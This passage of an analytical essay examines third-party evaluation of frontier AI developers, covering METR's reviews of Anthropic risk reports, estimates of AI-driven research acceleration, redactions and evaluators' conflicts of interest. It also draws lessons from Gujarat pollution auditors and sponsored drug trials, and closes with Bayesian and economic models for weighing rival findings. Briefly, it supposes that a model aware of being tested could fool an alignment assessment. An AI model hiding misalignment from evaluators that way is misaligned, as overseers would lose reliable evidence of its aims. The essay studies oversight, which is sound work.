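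The lack of further material probably handicapped the review more than the veto, which Anthropic did not use. A year earlier, METR had exposed a wrong answer by asking a follow-up question, which a reviewer cannot do with only a finished text. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that the changes made during publication were to METR's own review, mostly to its wording, and followed comments from Anthropic. By that account, uptake was at the lowest grade, unless Anthropic has since revised the chapter.

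A reviewer can still learn a good deal about how an argument holds together just by reading it. For example, Anthropic claims that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and supports this with four more modest findings. Two of them, from experience with earlier models and from the alignment assessment, are that such misalignment is "unlikely". The other two, from experiments with training processes that Anthropic designed to go wrong and from an examination of the training it actually used, are that it is "somewhat unlikely".

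Four modest findings can add up to strong evidence, but only if they could not all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a model is badly misaligned, and each finding divides those odds by three. The four together leave odds of one to 81, or about a 1% chance. If a model that recognises tests could have fooled both the alignment assessment and the people who were reassured by earlier models, two of the four findings may provide no evidence, and without them the chance is 10%. Anthropic lists unexpectedly common awareness of tests among the chapter's limitations. The problem resembles the common-cause failures that Lewis's group said nobody could quantify.

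The chapter also relies on safeguards to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist, but Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that they would succeed. The chapter's case therefore depends mostly on the claim that the misalignment doesn't exist, and a reviewer with limited time should start there.

### Public and private wording

METR's review of 5 November 2026 covered the automated research chapter of the same August report. This time METR could compare Anthropic's public statements with what the company had written privately.

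According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said a factor above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from the private figures for one leading indicator, and thought "roughly two" was a more informative description than "less than two".

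Anthropic's public sentence was a fair statement of its best guess. The company had also disclosed in August that it had become less confident, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that the models were scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to register further gains (Benzinga, 2026). But the factor of two mattered because the company's early-warning threshold depended on a doubling of the pace. The private version showed that Anthropic was almost at that threshold and might be over it, while the public version would have led readers to think it was some way below.

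METR and Anthropic both rated the danger as low, but they disagreed about whether a warning that Anthropic had designed to trigger early should already have been triggered.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

METR's companion assessment, published the same day, used the underlying data to answer the question. METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. They did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

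The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR compared how quickly the scores rose after October 2025 with how quickly they rose between March 2024 and then. A ratio of two would mean that Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

| Estimate | Result |
|---|---|
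| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| The same index, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | around 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The NRC's reactor study understated its error bounds in much the same way, but METR published the wider range itself.

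The figure of 1.4 is the hardest to reconcile with the headline claim. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If Anthropic progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, the baseline also makes the later pace look more impressive than it should. And the benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks with gradable answers, so the ratio may not carry over to open-ended work.

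METR had reasons beyond the index for its overall judgement, but readers cannot see most of them, and the team was not unanimous. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but omitted both the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Estimating how much of the acceleration came from AI was harder than measuring the acceleration itself. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more of them, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal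 polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR was right to treat this as very loose evidence, because people who set up experiments twelve times faster may still have to wait as long for a training run.

The 80% figure also bears on the disputed sentence in the August report. If the pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have improved its models at 1.2 times the old rate without that extra help, so the help made progress about 1.7 times faster. Anthropic publicly claimed that AI did not yet make its research twice as fast as it would be without AI. That can be true even if the overall pace has doubled, although this calculation leaves out whatever AI was already contributing before October 2025. The threshold, as Zinner describes it, concerns the overall pace and requires only that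 automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the gain. METR's central estimate is therefore right at the threshold, with a range that extends to both sides, and "plausibly crossed" is about the strongest conclusion the published numbers support.

### What the redactions removed

Anthropic's cuts removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

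The bottlenecks matter most to anyone worried about the coming year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious obstacle that would stop the pace from rising further. Readers cannot check this finding, because it depends on where METR looked.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, replied publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. The argument has some force on safety as well as commercial grounds, since a report warning of acceleration would partly defeat its purpose if it explained how to achieve it. But the same reasoning applies to nearly all the details that would let an outsider verify the finding. In the 2025 pilot,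 METR said that only two redactions had any bearing on its assessment, but a year later it told readers that they were depending on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Publishing everything might not have settled the matter either. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain how to combine it. A second group with access to the same files might well have reached 1.5 or 2.5.

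Anthropic controlled the scope as well as the text. It could decline individual requests, and partway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, and it disclosed the cancellation, so readers know which question went unanswered. But a company that can cancel a check midway could do so because the findings were starting to look bad.

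Anthropic announced within days that it had met the threshold. If METR caused this, the uptake reached the third grade, a changed estimate, but Anthropic also had other reasons to make the announcement. McCandlish's reply does little to settle the question, because he said that METR's conclusions matched his views without saying that they had changed them.

### Working from published documents

People without access had estimated the same acceleration from public information, and many arrived at lower figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that Anthropic's progress had jumped once, with its Mythos model, and had otherwise continued at its old rate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Scores from unreleased models made that argument hard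 to defend. Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who had helped investigate OpenAI, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Access was not the only way to arrive at a higher number, though. Anthropic's own system cards had already given estimates of about 1.7 for one model and at least 1.5 for another, and METR's result did not surprise Mowshowitz. He also says that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. If so, the finding is somewhat more believable, because it went against the assessors' expectations.

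An outside reader has no good way to detect an omission. In an earlier post on the August risk report, thezvi found it moderately reassuring and praised Anthropic for revealing problems it did not have to disclose, but only on the presumption that the company was not silently leaving out the worst. Leaving out the private wording about the factor of two was a mild omission of this kind, and it was discovered only because METR had read both versions.

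Readers can check whether the published evidence supports the published conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman did this for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's tests for dangerous abilities in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). His main complaint was that the companies usually did not explain why the results were reassuring when the models often seemed to perform well, especially on biological weapons and hacking. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind gave scores on six multiple-choice tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but did not compare them with human scores or say what result would have changed its conclusion.

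METR had raised almost the same objection from the inside when it asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical. Stein-Perlman could show that a reader had no grounds for believing the companies, but he could not tell whether they had better grounds that they hadn't published. METR could ask, and in May 2026 it also had its own test results to rely on.

Chemical and biological tests are hard for outside readers to review because publishing the questions could help an attacker. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a reporting standard developed in consultation with 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. Developers who follow it describe what each test measures, how they ran it and how the result affected their decisions. Readers could then compare two companies' reports item by item without seeing any dangerous questions. The standard improves how developers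 describe their tests, but a developer could meet it in full and still have run a test badly.

Scorecards cover more companies in less depth. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index. A panel of experts grades developers using their published documents, other public evidence and their answers to a questionnaire. The summer 2025 edition graded seven companies on 33 indicators. Anthropic did best with a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control. A Google DeepMind spokesperson responded that the company's approach to safety went well beyond what the index captured.

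That is probably true of every company on the list, but no outsider can check it. The reply changes neither the grade nor the company's claims, so the visible uptake is barely above the lowest grade. An index of this kind mostly rewards disclosure, so a company can improve its mark by publishing more without making its models safer. But publishing more also gives the next reviewer more claims to test. METR could fault Anthropic's survey in May 2026 only because Anthropic had put the survey in a risk report.

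## Who pays the assessor, and other ties to the assessed

Anthropic chose METR to review its risk reports, decided which files METR could see and is free not to invite it back. METR takes no fee for this work, but auditors in many industries also depend on fees from the companies they audit. Such an auditor has a reason to be lenient, whatever its contract allows it to publish. The best evidence of how much this incentive matters comes from factories in western India.

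### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor measures pollution on three visits and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The rules limited a private audit firm to three consecutive years with a plant, required its teams to renew their certification every two years, and let the regulator strike off anyone who filed inaccurate reports. Yet *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed the reports were unreliable. An audit often cost less than taking the readings it required, so some auditors were probably not taking them.

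In a two-year experiment, the researchers and the regulator changed the system for a random half of 473 plants. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit. An independent agency repeated a random sample of the readings on unannounced visits, and auditors knew the chance of a repeat check was 20%. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat ones.

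At the plants that kept the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often only just within it. The new system cut this share by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. Average pollution at plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if an auditor reported them accurately.

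Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from more honest auditors. This matters for AI because defenders of an evaluator often point to the integrity of its staff.

The researchers introduced all the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They have some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. METR has removed the fee, which was one of the problems in Gujarat, but the company still chooses its assessor. That leaves METR in a good position if the fee was the main problem, but not if it was the plant's power to choose its auditor.

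Gujarat's auditors were also easier to check than assessors of AI models. A second visit to a plant can show within weeks that the first pollution reading was probably wrong, whereas a second team examining whether a model conceals its aims may only produce another opinion.

### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has much more data on sponsorship, but the data are weaker evidence of cause because nobody assigns sponsors at random. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that in 2017 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Trials with industry sponsors reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often as other trials, with a 95% interval of 1.19 to 1.51. They reported favourable results on whether the treatment worked 1.27 times as often.

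Part of the gap may have an innocent explanation, since companies prefer to pay for trials of drugs they have good reason to think will work. Differences in trial quality, as measured by standard checks, did not explain the gap, but a sponsor can get a favorable result even from a well-run trial by comparing its drug with a weak treatment. OpenAI had a similar power when it limited METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident to seven questions.

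Sharing the cost with another funder may help a little. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and still did so in 80% of those with mixed funding, a modest difference.

### Fees, free tokens and donors

Some AI evaluators take money from AI companies. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but it discloses in *Support Us* that large AI companies such as Google also fund it. Epoch AI also created a mathematics benchmark in partnership with OpenAI.

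METR has stricter rules. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction. It names many of its donors and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. The rule on employees used to be looser. METR's founder once wrote, in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

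METR accepts large numbers of free tokens, which other users pay for. According to Bot Mutiny, METR disclosed that it took no payment for its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, but that Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the commentator SE Gyges (2026) argues that the free tokens are payment in kind, because tokens are the labs' main product and METR's would be worth many millions of dollars if it could resell them.

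Free tokens are a somewhat weaker tie than cash, since METR can't pay salaries with them and an evaluator needs a way to run the model. But METR also uses free tokens for its general research and engineering, and a company could stop providing them. METR could weaken this tie by buying the tokens it uses for other work, or at least by publishing how many it receives from each company.

Donors can also have a stake in the result. Gyges links Anthropic's investors to METR through Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the main funder of non-profit work on AI. Coefficient Giving's own main funders have invested in Anthropic, and it supported the Alignment Research Center, from which METR split off. METR's recent funding also includes $10 million from a programme at RAND, a research institute, that Coefficient Giving had financed. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money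 to reach METR, but concedes that he cannot prove it. RAND had its own reasons to support the work. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) describes RAND as running a parallel programme on the misuse of AI.

METR's published ban covers employees of frontier companies but does not mention investors in those companies. METR's listed supporters include donors who followed recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

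It is hard to say which findings such a donor would favor. An investor gains when the company does well, but a donor who funds research on catastrophic risk may also want evaluators to find it. A factory owner in Gujarat had no similar reason to want problems found. A donor also has less control than a client, because METR decides which assessments to do. Still, METR could remove much of the doubt by stating which large donors hold shares in the companies it assesses.

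Official bodies have similar ties. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the United Nations' AI panel had close links to donors who had financed the companies it assessed.

### Colleagues, spouses and future employers

People move both ways between AI companies and evaluators. Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR. She also reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson told her that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. But an appointment can influence people before it takes effect, so it would be more useful to know when talks about it began.

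METR has acknowledged such ties in general terms. Gyges quotes its statement that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify many METR staff, because an accountant would have to step aside after living with or dating the people under audit.

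An assessor's ties to a company bring knowledge as well as bias. Someone who has trained a frontier model has a better idea of where a test can go wrong and which questions a company would rather avoid. Former employees may bear grudges, so the bias does not always favour their old employer.

The need for future access is the hardest tie to remove. A company that dislikes a report can refuse to host the evaluators again, and METR has admitted that its need for good relations affected its Frontier Risk Report. METR still published its view in November that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold, though we can't know whether an evaluator without such ties would have written something different.

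### The Forum's conditions and a critic's loopholes

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that includes METR, tried to set common rules in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories. The letter calls for evaluators that are "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, frontier companies should not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and the evaluator should accept no reward that depends on its findings. The signatories also want companies to host several evaluators with different views, and funding to continue after an unflattering report.

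The condition on rewards does not remove all financial pressure on the assessor. A plant in Gujarat could influence its auditor without making the fee depend on the result, because it could hire a different auditor the next year. Funding that continues after a bad report would address this, but the letter does not specify who would provide it.

Anthropic's own criteria are similar in places. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, Anthropic named SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture had announced a large business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025, which appears to conflict with the Forum's condition on other significant business.

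The letter cites a more detailed standard, AEF-1, as one example of suitable terms. Transluce, METR and SecureBio were early adopters. Joe Bak-Coleman, a computational social scientist, criticised both documents in two blog posts, the second on 3 December.

The first, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), maps the links between AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. Bak-Coleman describes billionaires who invest in AI companies and also fund charities, charities that set up evaluators, and staff who move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He then applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether publishing the full details would give a reasonable outsider "materially less trust in the assessment". He suggests that few people would trust evaluators of BP and Shell who had such ties to the oil industry.

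The comparison is effective, but his map shows very different links in the same way. A past fellowship at a university centre that received a charity's money is a much weaker tie than a current job offer. His summary is also too broad to describe the whole Forum, as he acknowledges by naming the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, as an exception.

People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He replied with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a more specific and more damaging critique. AEF-1's checklist covers evaluation staff who "simultaneously work" for the company under assessment or a direct competitor. That wording leaves out recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, whereas the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

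Bak-Coleman gives three examples of this gap:

- One evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI and contributed to its system card for GPT-4o later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, but his former job does not appear in that report's checklist.

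The first example shows a fault in the form more than secrecy at METR. Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own disclosures, which AEF-1 did not require. Someone who read only the checklist would still have gotten the wrong impression. Even with disclosure, it is unclear whether the person should have worked on the assessment at all. The other two examples are weaker evidence of bias because both jobs had ended, but a line in each report mentioning the job would have let readers judge.

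AEF-1 also bars the company under assessment from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly forbid control by a competitor. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic had invested in it in April 2025. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The worry here would be that Goodfire is too harsh on OpenAI, so a tie to the industry need not favour the company under assessment.

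The Forum could close most of these gaps by adding a few lines to its checklist, such as a look-back period and questions about job talks and donors' shareholdings. It could also copy the American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology rule that a panellist with ties to a competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the relevant recommendations. None of this would change who chooses the evaluator, and Gujarat also had strict rules on paper.

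### Effective altruism and the shortage of outsiders

Evaluators have also faced political attacks over their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has focused heavily on catastrophic risks from AI. Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics had also singled out individuals at METR for their ties to effective altruism.

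These two complaints imply opposite biases, since an evaluator who is too close to the companies is likely to be too reassuring, and one who already believes that AI may destroy humanity is likely to be too alarming. Both complaints may be true of the same person, but the biases would not simply cancel out. Someone who believes in catastrophic risk might look very hard for signs that a model is deceptive and pay little attention to bias in hiring software. The movement's influence is therefore easiest to see in which subjects evaluators choose to study.

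Several American states want to license bodies to check AI systems. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) sensibly argue that these bodies should not decide for themselves which risks deserve regulation. They also call for evaluators to cover a much wider range of products. All four writers are affiliated with the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and two also with the company Humane Intelligence, so they may benefit from a larger market for evaluations.

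The current evaluators would be hard to replace. AI companies and safety officials told Axios, Curi's outlet, that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of the leading companies are well suited to the work. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, while Anthropic has thousands. METR's founder has written that the pay at AI companies makes recruiting harder.

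Large consultancies have more people and fewer links to effective altruism, but they often have AI companies as clients or suppliers. Eric Syphard, the head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Axios that many evaluations focus on performance and neglect matters such as how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. His firm sells evaluations, so he too has a product to promote. University researchers are an alternative, though some depend on the same donors. For now, few assessors with deep knowledge of frontier models are independent of both the industry and effective altruism.

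### What it would cost to loosen the ties

A longer look-back period for disclosure has almost no downside, but a ban on recent employees would exclude many people with useful expertise. If evaluation organizations applied PNAS's 48-month period as a ban in December 2026, it would reach back to just after ChatGPT's release and exclude nearly everyone who had worked at a leading AI company since then. They would lose less expertise with a cooling-off period, which would bar staff from joining a company for a set time after assessing it. But these organizations already struggle to match the companies' pay, and recruits would want compensation for giving up their best next job. A reasonable compromise would be a one-year cooling-off period for people who lead an assessment, with immediate withdrawal from the assessment by anyone who starts job talks with the company.

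If a third party assigned the assessors, the company could no longer choose them. In Gujarat the researchers could distribute hundreds of plants among many audit firms, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers and few teams qualified to assess them. A random draw might send a biosecurity group to examine safeguards against hacking, and new teams would spend weeks learning systems that their predecessors already understood. A neutral body could instead choose from a list of teams qualified for each subject, but developers would still have to admit people they had not selected to some of their most sensitive systems, and few would do so unless the law required it.

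The repeat checks are the easiest part of the Gujarat system to copy. A second team could rerun a random fifth of an evaluator's tests without the evaluator knowing which ones. This would work for benchmark scores or attempts to break a safeguard, but not for a forecast or METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research, because no correct answer is available to compare them with. A bonus for accuracy has the same limit, and might encourage evaluators to concentrate on whatever is easiest to verify.

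Philanthropy currently fills the funding gap, but it is unpredictable and too small, according to *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* in Tech Policy Press. The article proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that the leading developers founded, would bring the companies together and provide the first money. The amounts need not be large. If an assessor costs $500,000 a year, a $50 million fund would support 100, nearly three times METR's whole staff.

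A funding pool makes it harder for one company to punish one evaluator. But if the companies run the pool together, they can still favour evaluators who do not embarrass the industry. An independent board would need to control the money, and a compulsory levy would be safer than contributions that a company can stop. Kalkar and colleagues also want to separate the payer from the evaluator without burdening taxpayers. That would require setting up a new institution and protecting it from lobbying.

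Recent laws mostly stop short of this. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency designate verification bodies that demonstrate their independence, but no developer has to use one. Annual audits under Illinois's law start in 2028. If developers pick and pay their own auditors, Illinois will have the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, unless the state adds repeat checks or some control over the choice. A legal duty to commission an audit may achieve little by itself. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

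Public money can support challengers whom no company would choose. In 1974 the Canadian government appointed a judge, Thomas Berger, to hold an inquiry into a proposed gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley in the far north. On his recommendation, the government gave Indigenous organisations, environmental groups and others about C$1.8 million to take part. They hired their own experts and questioned the companies' witnesses. Berger asked applicants for funding to show that they represented an interest that deserved a hearing, had a record of concern for it, lacked the money to take part and would account for what they spent.

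In 1977 he recommended a ten-year delay to allow time to settle Indigenous land claims. The pipeline was never built, but the funded groups can't be given sole credit, because the national energy regulator also preferred a different route that year. Canada later made participant funding a regular part of federal environmental reviews. From 1988 to 1996, Ontario had a panel decide which opponents deserved support and required the company behind the project to pay them in advance.

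Ontario's version would suit AI well, because the developer would pay for its critic without choosing it. A panel could, for example, fund a university team to write a rival assessment of a developer's risk report. Some of the money would go to weak or repetitive work, and hearings would take longer. The team would need access to the developer's evidence, because otherwise it could only read the public version more carefully.

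Government grants also create a tie. METR lists the UK AI Security Institute among its funders. That funding would matter if METR had to judge one of the institute's claims about a model, but it does not compromise METR's reviews of Anthropic.

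## How far a rival finding should move a decision-maker

An assessor's ties to a company are a reason to give its findings less weight. When two reports conflict, an official can decide how much less by asking how likely each report would have been if the system were dangerous, and how likely if it were safe. This method is better than siding with the more senior author or splitting the difference, as some officials do, because those shortcuts waste information. Excluding a report for failing to meet a measurement standard, as experts did with the bucket brigades' air samples, also wastes information.

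### An invented example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest when written in odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this report if the system is unsafe ÷ chance of this report if it is safe)

Statisticians call the fraction in brackets the likelihood ratio. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not, so a 10% chance of danger means odds of 1 to 9.

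The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an official thinks a new AI model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The developer declares its models safe 95% of the time when they are, and 60% of the time when they are not, because it sometimes misses a danger or plays it down. Its assurance is therefore 0.63 times as likely (60/95) if the model is dangerous as if it is safe, which lowers the chance of danger to about 6.6%. The drop is small because the official would probably have heard the same thing about a dangerous model.

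An outsider then warns that the model is dangerous. How much this matters depends on the outsider:

| Who gives the warning | Chance of a warning if unsafe | Chance of a warning if safe | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful assessor | 70% | 10% | 7 | about 33% |
| A habitual alarmist | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | about 9.5% |

The alarmist misses fewer dangerous models than the careful assessor, but raises the alarm so often that one more warning means little.

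A counter-assessment can justify a different decision even when the developer is probably right. Suppose that delaying the release would prevent the harm entirely but would itself do one fifth as much harm. Delay is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 20%, so only the careful assessor's warning changes the decision. After that warning, the official should delay, even though the developer is still twice as likely to be right as wrong.

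The starting estimate matters too, so two officials can read the same reports correctly and still disagree. An official who initially put the chance of danger at 1% would raise it to only about 4% after hearing from the developer and the careful assessor, and would let the release go ahead.

### Interest, independence and past accuracy

A finding counts for more when it goes against the interest of whoever reports it. The developer in the example admits to danger 40% of the time when a model is unsafe and 5% of the time when it is safe, so its admission has a ratio of 8 and is slightly stronger evidence than the careful assessor's warning. By the same logic, an all-clear from the alarmist is more reassuring than one from the careful assessor. But someone's interest isn't always obvious. When Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for automated research, it was admitting to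 a risk, but it was also telling potential shareholders that its research was speeding up.

Agreement between assessors is weaker evidence when they share data or methods. If a second careful assessor also gives a warning, and their errors are independent, the chance of danger rises from 33% to 77%. If the second assessor would have repeated the first's conclusion regardless of the truth, the chance stays at 33%. Most real cases are in between. METR and Anthropic both rated the risk from automated research as low, but METR relied heavily on Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two separate investigations would have been.

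The assessor's error rates are the hardest figures to obtain. Suppose the careful assessor has reviewed ten models that turned out to be safe and wrongly warned about one. Its estimated false-alarm rate is 10%, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as about 45%. At that rate, the warning would raise the chance of danger only to about 10%. In this example, the warning justifies delay only if the false-alarm rate is below about 20%.

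For catastrophic risks, even a long track record might not show whether an assessor is reliable, since a model that caused no disaster may still have been dangerous. Officials could instead ask assessors for predictions that can be checked within months, such as the next model's score on a particular test, and record how often they are right. An assessor's track record also matters less when officials can check a finding directly, for example by trying a reported jailbreak themselves.

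### When rival advocates bring out the truth

Many assessors have a stake in the decision. Economists have studied when a decision-maker can learn the truth from such people. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) assumes that the decision-maker can verify the information the parties supply, so the parties can hide evidence but not invent it.

A well-informed, sceptical official can learn the truth from a single interested party. Suppose a developer has a test result between 1 (alarming) and 5 (reassuring), and the official knows the result exists. A developer with a 5 will publish it. Silence then implies a 4 or lower, so a developer with a 4 will publish too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. It stops working if the developer might plausibly not have run the test, because it could then be silent simply because it has no result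 to publish.

Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is generally not enough to bring out the truth when the official is less sophisticated or poorly informed. It works better when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. As the economists Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise it, for everything to come out, at least one party must want the truth known, whatever it is.

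In AI, the condition is harder to meet than it may seem. A developer wants people to know if its model is safe, and a campaign group wants them to know if it is dangerous. But whoever wants the truth known must also be able to prove it, and a campaign group usually can't see the developer's files. There may also be truths that neither side wants known. If a popular safety test turned out to be uninformative, that would embarrass both the developer that relied on it and the evaluator that designed it.

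*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) examines who has a reason to look for evidence. If a single investigator's reward depends on changing the official's decision, an investigator who has found a good argument for delay has no reason to look for one against it, because the two would cancel out and leave the decision unchanged. Two advocates, each rewarded for advancing one side, will both keep looking. This is a reason to fund a critic as well as a neutral reviewer, though the official should expect each advocate to leave out whatever hurts their case.

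Adding a rival can also backfire by discouraging a developer from publishing its evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, studied parties who lose something either by disclosing evidence or by concealing it. Suppose a developer has evidence that would make an official 80% confident that its model is safe, while silence would leave the official at 70%. If publishing reveals trade secrets worth as much to the developer as those ten points of confidence, it gains nothing overall by publishing. If an outside assessor will also report, the developer expects the assessor's findings to move the official towards 80% anyway, perhaps to 75% on average, because it believes its own evidence. Publishing would then gain it only five points, less than the trade secrets are worth, so it keeps quiet.

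A penalty for concealment reverses the effect. If the developer privately puts the chance of safety at 70% and its silence would leave the official at 80%, it expects the outsider to bring the official's estimate closer to 70%. The developer then gains less from silence, so the penalty is more likely to make it disclose. Kartik and colleagues prove that in their model an extra party always helps the official when concealment is costly. When disclosure is costly, an extra party can leave the official worse off, even if the two parties want opposite things.

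Their model assumes an official who always infers correctly why information was withheld, so it is only a rough guide to real regulators. But frontier developers do face high disclosure costs, since publishing can help competitors and attackers. More outside assessment could therefore make them publish less unless they are penalized for hiding serious findings. Kartik and colleagues cite the example of the $70 million fine NHTSA imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims.

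### The CIA's Team B

In 1976 the US government asked a group of outsiders to reassess its intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces. The CIA and other agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate of those forces each year. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board thought the estimates too complacent and proposed that outsiders examine the same secret data. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted the idea, but his successor, George Bush, agreed to it.

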